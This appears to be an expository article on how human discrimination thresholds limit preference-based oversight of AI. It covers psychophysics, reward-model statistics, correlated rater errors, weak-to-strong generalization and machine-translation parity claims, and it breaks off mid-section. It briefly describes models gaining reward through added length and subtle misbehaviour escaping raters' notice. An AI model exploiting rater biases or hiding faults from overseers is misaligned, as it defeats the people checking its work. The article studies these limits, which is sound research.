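# Human discrimination thresholds as a limit on preference-based oversight of AI

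## Discrimination thresholds and training on human comparisons

A discrimination threshold is the smallest difference between two things that a person can detect at an agreed rate. Psychologists have measured such thresholds for weights, lights and tones since the nineteenth century. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers use human comparisons to train and rank many models. In each comparison, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. As models improve, more pairs consist of two strong answers, and a rater who cannot tell them apart gives the developer little to train on.

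Nobody has yet treated the smallest difference that raters can detect as a subject of its own. The relevant research is split between machine learning and psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical differences to perceived ones. The two fields are already linked, since the formula that most developers use to learn from raters' choices goes back to a psychophysical law of 1927.

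### The just-noticeable difference

The German anatomist Ernst Heinrich Weber had people compare lifted weights and found that the smallest difference they could detect grew in proportion to the weight itself. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 needs 210 grams to notice a change from 200. Weber's student Gustav Fechner expressed this finding mathematically as Weber's law in *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860), the book that founded psychophysics. Fechner also proposed his own law, that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011) showed in *The Fechnerian Idea* that both of his derivations of this law start from the principle that the ratio of two stimuli determines how different they feel. Neither derivation uses just-noticeable differences, although a common account says Fechner reached the law by adding them up.

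The just-noticeable difference (JND) is not a sharp cutoff, although the name suggests one. A person who repeatedly lifts 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other will usually call the 20 heavier, but will sometimes choose the 18. Fechner explained that the same weight produces a slightly different sensation each time because the nervous system is noisy. On this view, when the person answers wrongly, the lighter weight did feel heavier on that occasion, so the answer was not a guess.

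So a JND means nothing until someone names a success rate. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, restated Weber's law with that in mind: the ratio between two magnitudes that people discriminate correctly in any specified share of attempts is constant. The customary share is 75%. In a forced choice, where the observer must pick one of two items and may not call a tie, blind guessing yields 50%, so 75% lies halfway between guessing and perfection. (Other authors report the difference that people notice half the time, which is another quantity.)

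The psychometric function relates the size of the true difference to the share of correct choices. For forced choices between two options, the curve starts at 50%, climbs, and flattens near 100%. It has no jump at the just-noticeable difference (JND), and a difference well below that threshold still produces more correct choices than wrong ones.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Often a rater sees one answer and must report whether it contains a fault. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, covers this case. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some amount of evidence for a fault, that this amount varies randomly and follows a normal distribution, and that faulty answers give more evidence on average. The rater's sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the average evidence from faulty and clean answers, measured in standard deviations of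 the rater's noise. The rater reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion, c.

Both quantities follow from two observed rates. The hit rate H is the share of faulty answers that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of clean answers that the rater flags by mistake. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through an observer who sees 60 trials with a signal and 60 without, and scores 47 hits and 21 false alarms. H is then 0.783 and F is 0.35, which gives d′ = 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.169. The formula for c gives about −0.20, and the negative sign marks an observer slightly too ready to say yes.

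Plain accuracy mixes up sensitivity and criterion. Suppose one rater catches 84% of faults and wrongly flags 16% of clean answers, while a colleague catches 98% and wrongly flags half. With equal numbers of faulty and clean answers, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. The colleague detects faults just as well and only needs to demand more evidence before flagging an answer. The same problem arises when language models are the observers. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two small models on a test of when to call a software tool in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. The models reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples.

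The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In Landy's example of baggage screening, the rarity of bombs gives a screener reason to demand strong evidence before flagging a bag, but the harm of missing one is a reason to accept weak evidence. People set their criterion badly under these conditions, which also apply to a rater checking a strong model's answers for rare dangerous ones.

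A forced choice avoids much of this trouble, since the rater only has to pick the answer that makes the better impression. (As Landy notes, people can still lean toward whichever item comes first or second.) If each impression carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two impressions averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2. The rater chooses correctly whenever that difference comes out positive, which happens with probability

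p = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Setting p to 0.75 gives d′/√2 = 0.674, and so d′ ≈ 0.95. One JND is therefore a little less than one unit of the rater's noise. At a d′ of 0.2, about a fifth of that, the rater still chooses correctly 56% of the time. The distance of such a rate from 50%, here 0.06, is the preference margin.

### From Thurstone to the reward model

Thurstone had arrived at this formula decades before signal detection theory, while trying to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of schoolchildren's compositions. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used people's inconsistency as the ruler. If judges often disagree with themselves about two specimens, the specimens lie close together on the scale of perceived excellence. If they hardly ever do, the specimens lie far apart. In symbols,

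S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and x₁₂ is the z-value of the share of judgments that favour the first. The two σ's measure how much the impression of each specimen fluctuates, and r is the correlation between those fluctuations. If the fluctuations are equal and uncorrelated, and σ is the unit, the law simplifies to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂. This is the forced-choice formula solved for d′, with a distance in perceived excellence in place of d′.

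After the move from weights to handwriting, judgments could no longer be checked with an instrument, as a balance checks which weight is heavier. Thurstone accepted that the proportions in the law "are not proportions of 'correct' judgments" and only record how often people judge alike. A 75% vote for one answer therefore puts it one JND ahead in perceived quality, but someone has to establish by other means whether it really is better.

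Thurstone also extended his law from one person who judges the same pair many times to a group whose members each judge it once. He thought this safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Raters of AI answers may well be split. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) attributes the noise in their choices to subjective criteria, differences in how much raters weight each criterion, and poor perception of the differences between items. Only the last is a matter of discrimination. A 60–40 vote can come from a group whose members all faintly perceive the same advantage, or from two groups that see the differences clearly but have different preferences.

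In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model of paired comparisons that does nearly the same job with simpler arithmetic. It gives every item a score s, and the probability that item 1 beats item 2 is

P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

*Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's model as members of one statistical family. Thurstone's uses the bell curve, and Bradley and Terry's uses the logistic curve. The choice matters little in practice. If one scales the curves to agree at 75%, Thurstone's gives 92% at a d′ of 2 and Bradley and Terry's gives 91%.

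Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the Bradley-Terry model to work in a loop. Developers have a language model write two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters choose between them. The developers then fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number r(x, y). Fitting means minimising, across all pairs,

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

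where y⁺ is the answer that the rater chose, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is now the logistic function. Reinforcement learning next adjusts the language model toward answers with higher reward. The developers can then collect comparisons of the adjusted model's answers and go round again.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the most common way to train a reward model, but warns that preference data are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the fit adjusts the reward model's win probabilities to match the raters' actual win rates.

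A perfectly fitted reward model would thus reproduce the raters' confusion along with their judgment. It measures reward in units of the raters' noise, and a reward gap of 1.10 is one JND. The table converts between the scales, including Elo points, the chess-style ratings that some leaderboards report. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Share choosing the better answer | Preference margin | Reward gap (Bradley-Terry) | Elo gap |
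|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.03 | 0.11 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.06 | 0.23 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.14 | 0.57 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.42 | 2.46 | 428 |

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that every item is equally hard to judge, an assumption Thurstone distrusted. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, he imagined three handwriting specimens, each better than the last and 1.5 times as ambiguous. Judges prefer the second to the first 71% of the time, and the third to the second just as often, although the difference in quality between the second and third is 1.5 times as large. Thurstone thought equal ambiguity was a fair assumption for lifted weights but an unlikely one for English composition. If strong AI answers are longer or more technical than weak ones, and raters' impressions of them fluctuate more, a standard reward model will underestimate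 real improvements.

### Where human comparisons remain in use

By 2026, human choices are one of several sources of training signal. When a task has a right answer, developers can automatically reward the model for a correct mathematical result or for code that passes its tests. For other tasks, they may use AI feedback, in which another model compares answers, or rubrics, which are written criteria that a person or a model uses to check an answer. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

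Some pairs do not need a rater. A developer can prompt a model once with an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase" and once without it, then label the answer that follows the instruction as better.

Humans still do a large part of the work. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces produce the comparison data for the most popular language models. A small contract costs about $500,000 and may run for six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early material. Companies also show users two answers during everyday use and record which one they pick. As an example of how noisy these data can be, Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers with very similar content. Public leaderboards collect votes too. The best known, Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million after it began selling comparison tests to companies.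 The leading laboratories have not disclosed how they divide their training between human and AI preferences.

Developers collect comparisons in different formats. Some interfaces let raters choose a tie, while Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forced them to favor one response. In most cases, though, developers reduce the rating to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model, so a strong preference and a faint one get the same label.

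Asking people to compare answers makes sense because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a rater may be unable to follow a long proof or check a large program. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided, such as giving the rater an AI-written critique or having two models argue opposite sides. AI feedback and rubrics still depend partly on human judgment, because developers commonly test an AI judge by its agreement with human raters, and people write or approve many of the rubrics.

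### Does Weber's law apply to text?

Under Weber's law, a heavier weight needs a larger increase before anyone notices the difference. The law relates discrimination to the magnitude of a stimulus, and the quality of a text has no physical magnitude, so it does not imply that a better AI answer needs a larger improvement before anyone notices. The law of comparative judgment does not require such a magnitude, so it suits text, but for the same reason it cannot substitute for Weber's law.

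Weber's law does not apply to a reward model's scores, because the law is about ratios and the scores have no true zero. Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes their ratios but leaves every predicted choice the same, so it makes no sense to call one answer 5% better than another based on their scores.

The prediction depends on which magnitude is chosen. Suppose two answers each make 100 factual claims, one with a single error and the other with two. The worse answer has twice as many errors but only about 1% fewer correct claims (98 instead of 99). In a weaker pair, with 11 and 12 errors, the ratio of errors falls to 1.09, while the number of correct claims (89 and 88) still differs by about 1%. The stronger pair should therefore be much easier to tell apart than the weaker one if the magnitude is the number of errors, but almost equally hard if it is the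 number of correct claims.

Research on how people judge numbers of objects gives the error-counting version some support. *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks* summarises the field as showing that people take in up to about four items quickly and precisely, and that for larger sets their JND grows in proportion to the number. *Perceptual grouping, not covert attention, drives the connectedness effect in the ANS* describes the dependence on ratio as consistent across cultures, ages and species. The proportionality is open to dispute. In *Do estimates of numerosity really adhere to Weber's law?*, Testolin and McClelland (2020) re-examined the data from two studies that others had cited as model cases and asked whether they fit.

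A larger difficulty is that these experiments use objects in plain view, whereas a rater has to find an error before counting it. Suppose a rater finds each error independently with a probability of one half, prefers the answer with fewer found errors, and flips a coin when the counts are equal. The rater then picks the better answer 69% of the time with one error against two, and 58% of the time with 11 against 12, so the stronger pair is still easier to judge. But the errors that survive in strong answers may well be subtler. If the rater finds only one in five of those, the rate for one error against two also drops to 58%, and the stronger pair is no easier to judge than the weaker one.

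If raters judge overall worth without counting anything, Weber's law may instead predict that two excellent answers need a wider gap in quality than two mediocre ones before raters can tell them apart. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Hussain Shuler (2014), in *A temporal basis for Weber's law in value perception*, argued on theoretical grounds that Weber's law in the perception of time can produce Weber's law in the perception of value. The prediction assumes that raters sense the quality of an answer as they might sense the size of a reward. Applying a model of how animals value rewards to readers of text is speculative, and nobody appears to have tested it.

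Any such test would also need to account for raters' motives. *How animals discriminate between stimulus magnitudes*, a meta-analysis, cautions that a test of Weber's law needs a single defined axis and that choices reflect motivation as well as perception. A rater who picks the shorter answer may have noticed the extra detail in the longer one but not wanted it.

Weber's law is an approximation even for the senses. Penconek (2025), in *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition*, reports that it broadly holds for vision, hearing, pressure, smell and taste, with the largest departures for dim light. People discriminate the brightness of dim lights worse than the law predicts, but they discriminate small numbers of items, below about five, better than it predicts. If answers are measured by how many errors they contain, good answers fall at the low end of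 the scale, which is the range of most interest and the one where the laboratory findings agree least.

Weber's law therefore gives no independent reason to expect better answers to be harder to compare. They could still become harder to compare if the true differences between them shrink, or if raters' judgments become noisier as the material gets more difficult.

### The ceiling argument

Those plainer reasons are enough to make the following argument that human discrimination sets an upper limit on what preference-based oversight can achieve.

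1. For qualities that no automatic check covers, developers steer a model by raters' choices, usually through a reward model.
2. The rate at which raters pick the better answer falls toward 50% as the difference they perceive shrinks relative to their own noise.
3. As models improve, this happens to most of the pairs that raters see. Some become close pairs, in which the answers are almost equally good. Others contain a hidden difference, meaning that the answers differ greatly in a way that raters do not see.
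4. Choices near 50% tell the developer almost nothing about which answer is better, and collecting more of them does not help.
5. A reward model cannot hold distinctions that are missing from the choices behind it, and training a language model against those rewards cannot put them back.
6. AI feedback, rubrics and scalable oversight cannot supply the missing distinctions either, because people must judge whether these methods work, and they do so with the same limited sensitivity.
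7. Therefore there is a level of quality and safety, fixed by what raters can discriminate, beyond which preference-based oversight cannot take a model.

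## Why small differences are costly to detect, and when more votes do not help

The fourth step of the ceiling argument is that choices near 50% give the developer almost no information, and that collecting more of them does not help. Signal detection theory supports the first claim but not the second. The psychometric function has no cutoff, so enough votes will reveal even a difference far below the just-noticeable difference. On this view, differences below the threshold take more votes to detect, and the threshold becomes a ceiling only if raters' errors fail to cancel when the developer adds up the votes.

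### The price of a small difference

The psychometric function is nearly straight around its centre, where the preference margin is about 0.28 d′. (The 0.28 is the height of the bell curve at its peak, 0.40, divided by √2.) Showing that a margin is more than luck takes about

n = 2.63 / margin²

votes, by the rule that Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives for a 90% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. At a d′ of 0.1 the margin is 0.028, and n is about 3,300. At one JND, n is about 42. Because the rule squares the margin, halving a difference quadruples the number of votes.

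These votes can be spread across different pairs of answers. A developer comparing two models, for example, can spread them over 3,300 prompts. A reward model also pools votes, since it learns from many pairs that differ in the same respect. A large dataset could therefore reveal a slight preference for, say, correct units even if no single rater reliably spotted the mistakes.

In *Wisdom of crowds benefits perceptual decision making across difficulty levels*, Saha Roy, Mazumder and Das (2021) flashed 800 photographs for 50 milliseconds each and asked 18 volunteers how confident they were that a named object was present. Individuals made more errors on the harder pictures, and combining their judgments cut the errors significantly. A weighted average of the confidence ratings did better than a majority vote.

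The theory predicts that advantage. With a d′ of 0.2 and fully independent noise, averaging 100 raters' impressions gives the right answer 92% of the time, while counting their votes gives it about 87% of the time, because a vote discards how strongly each rater leaned.

### Raters who err together

Pooling cancels only those errors that raters make independently. Suppose that m raters each have a sensitivity of d′ and that the noise in their impressions has correlation r. Averaging their impressions leaves the true difference unchanged and multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 + (m − 1)r)/m. The group's sensitivity is therefore

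d′ × √( m / (1 + (m − 1)r) )

This grows with the square root of m without limit if r is zero, but levels off at d′/√r if r is positive. The table gives the number of independent votes that Lee's rule requires and the share of pairs on which a group's average impression favours the better answer.

| Sensitivity of one rater (d′) | Votes needed | 100 raters, r = 0 | 100 raters, r = 0.1 | Unlimited raters, r = 0.1 |
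|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,300 | 76% | 58% | 59% |
| 0.2 | 830 | 92% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 140 | over 99% | 86% | 87% |
| 0.95 | 42 | over 99% | 98% | 98% |

At a d′ of 0.2, a correlation of just 0.1 between raters removes most of the benefit of using 100 raters. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same limit as an effective number of voters. At that correlation, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

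The shared part of the noise might come from an awkward opening sentence that puts every rater off. It affects everyone who judges that pair in the same way, so adding raters does not average it out. With unlimited raters and a d′ of 0.2, the majority prefers the better answer in 67% of pairs and, with equal statistical confidence, the worse one in the other 33%. A developer in this position should buy votes on new pairs instead of more votes on old ones, because awkward openings will sometimes hurt the better answer and sometimes the worse, so their effects tend to cancel across pairs.

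Experiments on groups show the same pattern. In *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection* (Hays, 1995), eight people judged, alone or in groups of up to seven, whether the readings on nine gauges came from a "signal" or from noise. Group sensitivity rose with the number of members and fell when Hays correlated the readings that different members saw. In *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, two people's pooled estimates were more accurate than one person's, but adding people beyond 20 helped very little.

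It is less clear how strongly errors are correlated among raters of AI answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for AI judges on questions about what follows from a short text. On the main dataset, the errors of nine models correlated at 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

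Human panels in the same study were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. That comparison probably makes people look better than they are, because the answer key was the majority verdict of 100 human raters. If most raters made the same mistake, it would have been counted as the right answer.

### Biases that a larger crowd amplifies

New pairs do not help if raters share the same bias on all of them. Suppose the better answer has an advantage of 0.2 in d′, but the worse one has tidier formatting, which shifts every rater's impression by 0.3 in its favour. One rater then picks the better answer 47% of the time. The pooled impression of 100 otherwise independent raters is right 24% of the time, and that of 1,000 is right 1% of the time. As Hays recounts the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, adding members makes a group more accurate if its members do better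 than chance and less accurate if they do worse.

Votes correlate with surface features of the answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models in Compar:IA, a French-language comparison site. After adjustment for other measured properties of the answers, bold type and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which covers 5,168 comparisons of clinical answers, length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more of the preferences than real differences in safety did.

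Neither result proves that raters were wrong, since clear and complete answers can be better answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate a preference for length from a preference for quality. Raters who compared answers ranked them in nearly the quality order that the researchers had built in, with a rank correlation of 0.908. About 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length, but the better answers were also mostly longer.

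Preferring longer answers makes raters more accurate when longer answers are better. Reinforcement learning can break this link, because a model gains reward by adding length whether or not the extra text is any good. Raters may then be right less than half the time, in which case Condorcet's theorem implies that collecting more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

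The calculations so far treat d′ as given, and a vote near 50% does not reveal why d′ is small. The two answers may form a close pair, or they may contain a hidden difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, puts both cases into one equation. For each pair of answers,

log-odds = η + βΔ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks a given answer, so a 56% chance has log-odds of 0.24. Δ is the true difference in reward, which Xing defines as the difference a person would find after considering all the relevant information and applying the intended standard. The multiplier β, which Xing calls attention, is zero or more and measures how strongly that difference affects the rater's choice. The default η is a bias unrelated to the true difference, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or the one with familiar formatting.

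The equation is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather only as much information as is worth the effort. In its standard form, a person's choices follow a logistic curve whose steepness is one divided by the cost of information. Xing uses the equation as a working model motivated by this theory and does not derive it in full generality.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every default is zero and every β is the same. If β is 1, a 56% vote indicates a true difference of 0.24, so the pair is close. If β is 0.05, the same vote indicates a difference of 4.8, which would produce a 99% vote if raters gave it full attention. A standard reward model records 0.24 in both cases. Xing argues that this is especially dangerous for safety, because subtle misbehaviour is one of the hidden differences.

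Attention also determines how many votes a developer needs. Suppose the defaults are zero, the votes are independent, and the task is to decide which of two answers is better when they differ by δ. To keep the probability of a wrong verdict at or below a, the number of votes must be at least

n ≥ 4(1 − 2a)² / (β²δ²)

For a δ of 1 and an error rate of 5%, this gives a minimum of four votes if β is 1, 324 if β is 0.1, and 32,400 if β is 0.01. The real requirement is higher. If β is zero, each vote is equivalent to a fair coin toss, so no number of votes is enough.

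More votes cannot reveal a difference if raters pay no attention or if their default outweighs βΔ, but independent noise alone never imposes such a limit. Outside those two cases, a developer gains as much from doubling raters' attention as from collecting four times as many votes.

### A fitted ranking that contradicts every majority

Uneven attention can also corrupt a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, but attention varies from pair to pair, perhaps because B and C share a layout that makes C's mistakes stand out. In one setting where Xing reports this effect, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time.

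With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A is the best answer and raters prefer it to B. Collecting more votes in the same proportions makes the scores more precise but does not correct the ranking.

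A consistency check can detect data of this kind. If each answer has a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A over B, B over C, C over A) must sum to zero. In the example they sum to 2.0. But a set of votes can pass this test and still mislead. If raters favor bullet points by the same amount in every comparison, the scores can include that preference without any inconsistency, and the reward model treats bullet points as part of an answer's quality.

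A better statistical model cannot fix this from the votes alone. Xing proves that, for any set of true rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed votes exactly. If the defaults are known to be zero, the votes show which answer in each pair is better, but finding the size of the gap requires other information, because raising β has the same effect on the votes as shrinking Δ.

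### Evidence from chatbot votes and tilted bars

Xing looked for loops that do not cancel in 57,477 votes from the Arena leaderboard, then called Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. About 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds was of a kind that no set of scores can reproduce. Sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average, and it produced a share of at least 4.2% in about 8 of every 1,000 simulations.

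This shows that a single score per model cannot exactly account for the votes, but the misfit is tiny. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Counting ties as half a win for each side makes the evidence against a single score borderline.

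We also cannot tell from the votes whether attention caused the loops. The votes combine many prompts and raters, and the loops may arise because one model is better at code while another is better at poetry. Xing accepts this and describes the finding as consistent with the theory but not unique evidence for it. The test would also miss any bias that the scores can represent, so a small misfit is only weak evidence that the votes are unbiased.

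To observe β directly, Xing used an experiment in which the true difference is known. Tavares, Perona and Rangel had 25 people make 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The gap between the bars ranged from zero to three steps. The slope of the psychometric function, which corresponds to β, was 1.14 for the whole group but ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across individuals. At a gap of one step, the participant with the flattest curve would choose correctly 61% of the time, and the one with the steepest 94%. Because the number of votes required depends on the square of β, this sixfold spread means the least sensitive participant would have to supply about 36 times as many votes on a small gap as the most sensitive.

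The experiment also recorded how long each choice took. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap because people chose faster when the gap was larger, taking 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. An extra second spent looking at one bar went with a 0.91 rise in the log-odds of choosing it. People may look longer at the bar they are already about to choose, so the gaze need not have caused the choice.

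Xing concludes that annotation platforms should record response times, because they could help to distinguish a close pair from a large difference that raters failed to resolve. The bar data only partly support this. Both bars were in plain view, so people were slow when the gap was small. A rater who overlooks a false claim in a long answer doesn't find the choice difficult, and might decide quickly or slowly for other reasons. It is unknown whether response times can reveal differences that raters miss in text.

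### Oversight as a budget

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the more central case for oversight is an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which people could understand given enough time. Oversight is then limited by how much labour a developer can afford per action, and scalable oversight aims to get better judgments from the same amount of human time. He grants that some actions of a very capable AI may be beyond human understanding, but thinks people often wrongly picture that as the main problem.

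This fits Xing's equation well if raters are more attentive when they spend more time on each pair. If doubling the time doubles β, the developer needs a quarter as many votes at twice the price, which halves the total cost. Shlegeris raises a similar possibility for training. If larger models learn more from each label, the best strategy may be to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each. He expects much of the danger to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people, and he finds it implausible that a check using the project's whole budget would miss a dangerous action by such a system.

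He also concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. If checking one action costs more than the entire project, it doesn't matter in practice whether people could in principle have understood that action.

Xing's result raises a more immediate problem. A developer with a limited budget has to choose which pairs deserve an expensive second look, but the votes do not distinguish close pairs from pairs with hidden differences. Re-examining every even split would waste most of the money if nearly all of them are close pairs, and it would miss the pairs on which a shared bias has produced a confident majority for the worse answer. Shlegeris's argument replaces the fixed limit in the ceiling argument with one that depends on spending, but the developer still needs another way to decide where to spend.

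### Students that outperform their teachers

The fifth step of the ceiling argument is that a reward model cannot make distinctions that are missing from raters' choices. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) tests a version of this claim by training a model at the level of GPT-4 on labels from one at the level of GPT-2. The weaker model stands in for human raters who supervise a system more capable than themselves. The stronger model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two, although it was trained to match the weaker model's labels, including the mistakes.

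One explanation is that the student already knows the relevant concepts and needs the labels only to learn which ones to apply. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the process as drawing features out of the student's latent knowledge. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify pre-training, the initial training on a large body of general data, as the essential condition. A shortage of labels also contributes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student with no built-in advantage over its teacher and points out that the student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly from limited examples.

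How much a student model can learn from a weaker supervisor depends heavily on the type of error in the supervisor's labels. Yao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the student improves at first and then stalls at a level set by the supervisor's bias. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns that training for too long makes the student copy the weak model's errors.

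*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) gives a more hopeful result in a simplified mathematical setting, where the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's as data grow. If the teacher's error is mostly random and the teacher is not already optimally tuned, a well-configured student can always achieve this. If the teacher's error is mostly bias, the student can achieve it only in some settings.

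A developer can also discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict which of the weak model's labels are correct from that model's internal activity, then trains the student only on the labels predicted to be correct. Repeating the procedure with each student as the next teacher compounds the gains. Human raters provide no comparable record of internal activity, although their stated confidence might be a rough substitute.

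These results refute the fifth step as the ceiling argument states it. Labels that are right 56% of the time can train a reward model to be right much more often, if the errors are scattered and the model can already represent the distinction. But a strong model can also represent raters' consistent preference for confident prose, and the labels reflect that preference just as clearly. The experiments on language models also had correct answers to test the student against. A developer with only raters' votes may train a reward model that judges better than the raters but be unable to show it.

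### Differences that nobody notices

A more basic objection is that if raters cannot tell two answers apart even after many votes, the difference may not matter. Whether this is right depends on why the developer consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for them. Raters may extend the developer's own judgment to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave.

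The objection fails when raters provide evidence about a fact. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. A wrong dose harms the patient whether or not any rater notices it, and an even vote means only that the raters could not judge that question reliably. The mathematics of pooling votes applies to raters in this role, because it assumes there is a better answer to find.

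The objection is much stronger for style, where Coyne sees no objective fact and leaves the decision mainly to the developer. If no reader can tell that one answer is warmer than another, the extra warmth has little value.

Authority is the difficult case. Coyne compares a representative group of raters to a small legislature, whose decisions give developers reasons to act but are not evidence of anything. He recommends this role for questions such as whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy. But raters who never noticed a political slant in an answer have not approved the slant, just as a legislature that passes a bill without reading one of its clauses has hardly exercised judgment on that clause. To check, a developer can point out the slant and ask the raters to choose again. If their choices stay evenly split, the objection holds for that difference.

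Some differences are hard to detect because they rarely appear in a comparison. Suppose one model makes a dangerous error in one answer out of 1,000 and another in one out of 2,000. Over a million answers each, the first makes 500 more errors, but in more than 99.8% of comparisons neither answer contains one. Suppose also that raters notice every error but choose at random when they see none. Their preference margin would be 0.00025, which by Lee's rule takes about 42 million votes to detect. If the same raters could call a tie whenever they saw no error, about 63,000 comparisons would be enough.

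## Machine translation: small gains and claims of human parity

Machine translation researchers had to compare outputs of nearly equal quality several years before chatbot developers did. Hidden differences are also easier to study in translation, because raters can check each translation against its source and compare it with professional translations. Much of the evidence comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research groups translate the same texts each year and people judge the results.

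### A tie between machine and translator

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a 0-to-100 slider to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and professional translations 68.5, with at least 1,827 scores for each. Google Translate averaged 54.1.

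This definition makes parity easier to reach with a less sensitive test, such as a careless evaluation, because the test is less likely to find a significant difference. But too few votes can't fully explain the parity result, because the same scores put all of Microsoft's research systems significantly ahead of a set of Google Translate outputs that people had corrected. That set averaged 67.3, only 1.3 points below one of the Microsoft systems. If the professional translations were much better than the machine's, something in the evaluation's design kept the scores from reflecting it.

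### Whole documents and professional raters

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that rating translations one sentence at a time favored the machine. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, whereas a human translator reads the whole article, so some of the machine's errors appear only when a reader compares sentences. The researchers hired professional translators to compare the machine and human translations side by side, either as single sentences or as whole articles of about eight sentences. Some raters saw the Chinese source and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning, while others saw only the translations and chose the better English. Both groups could also call a tie.

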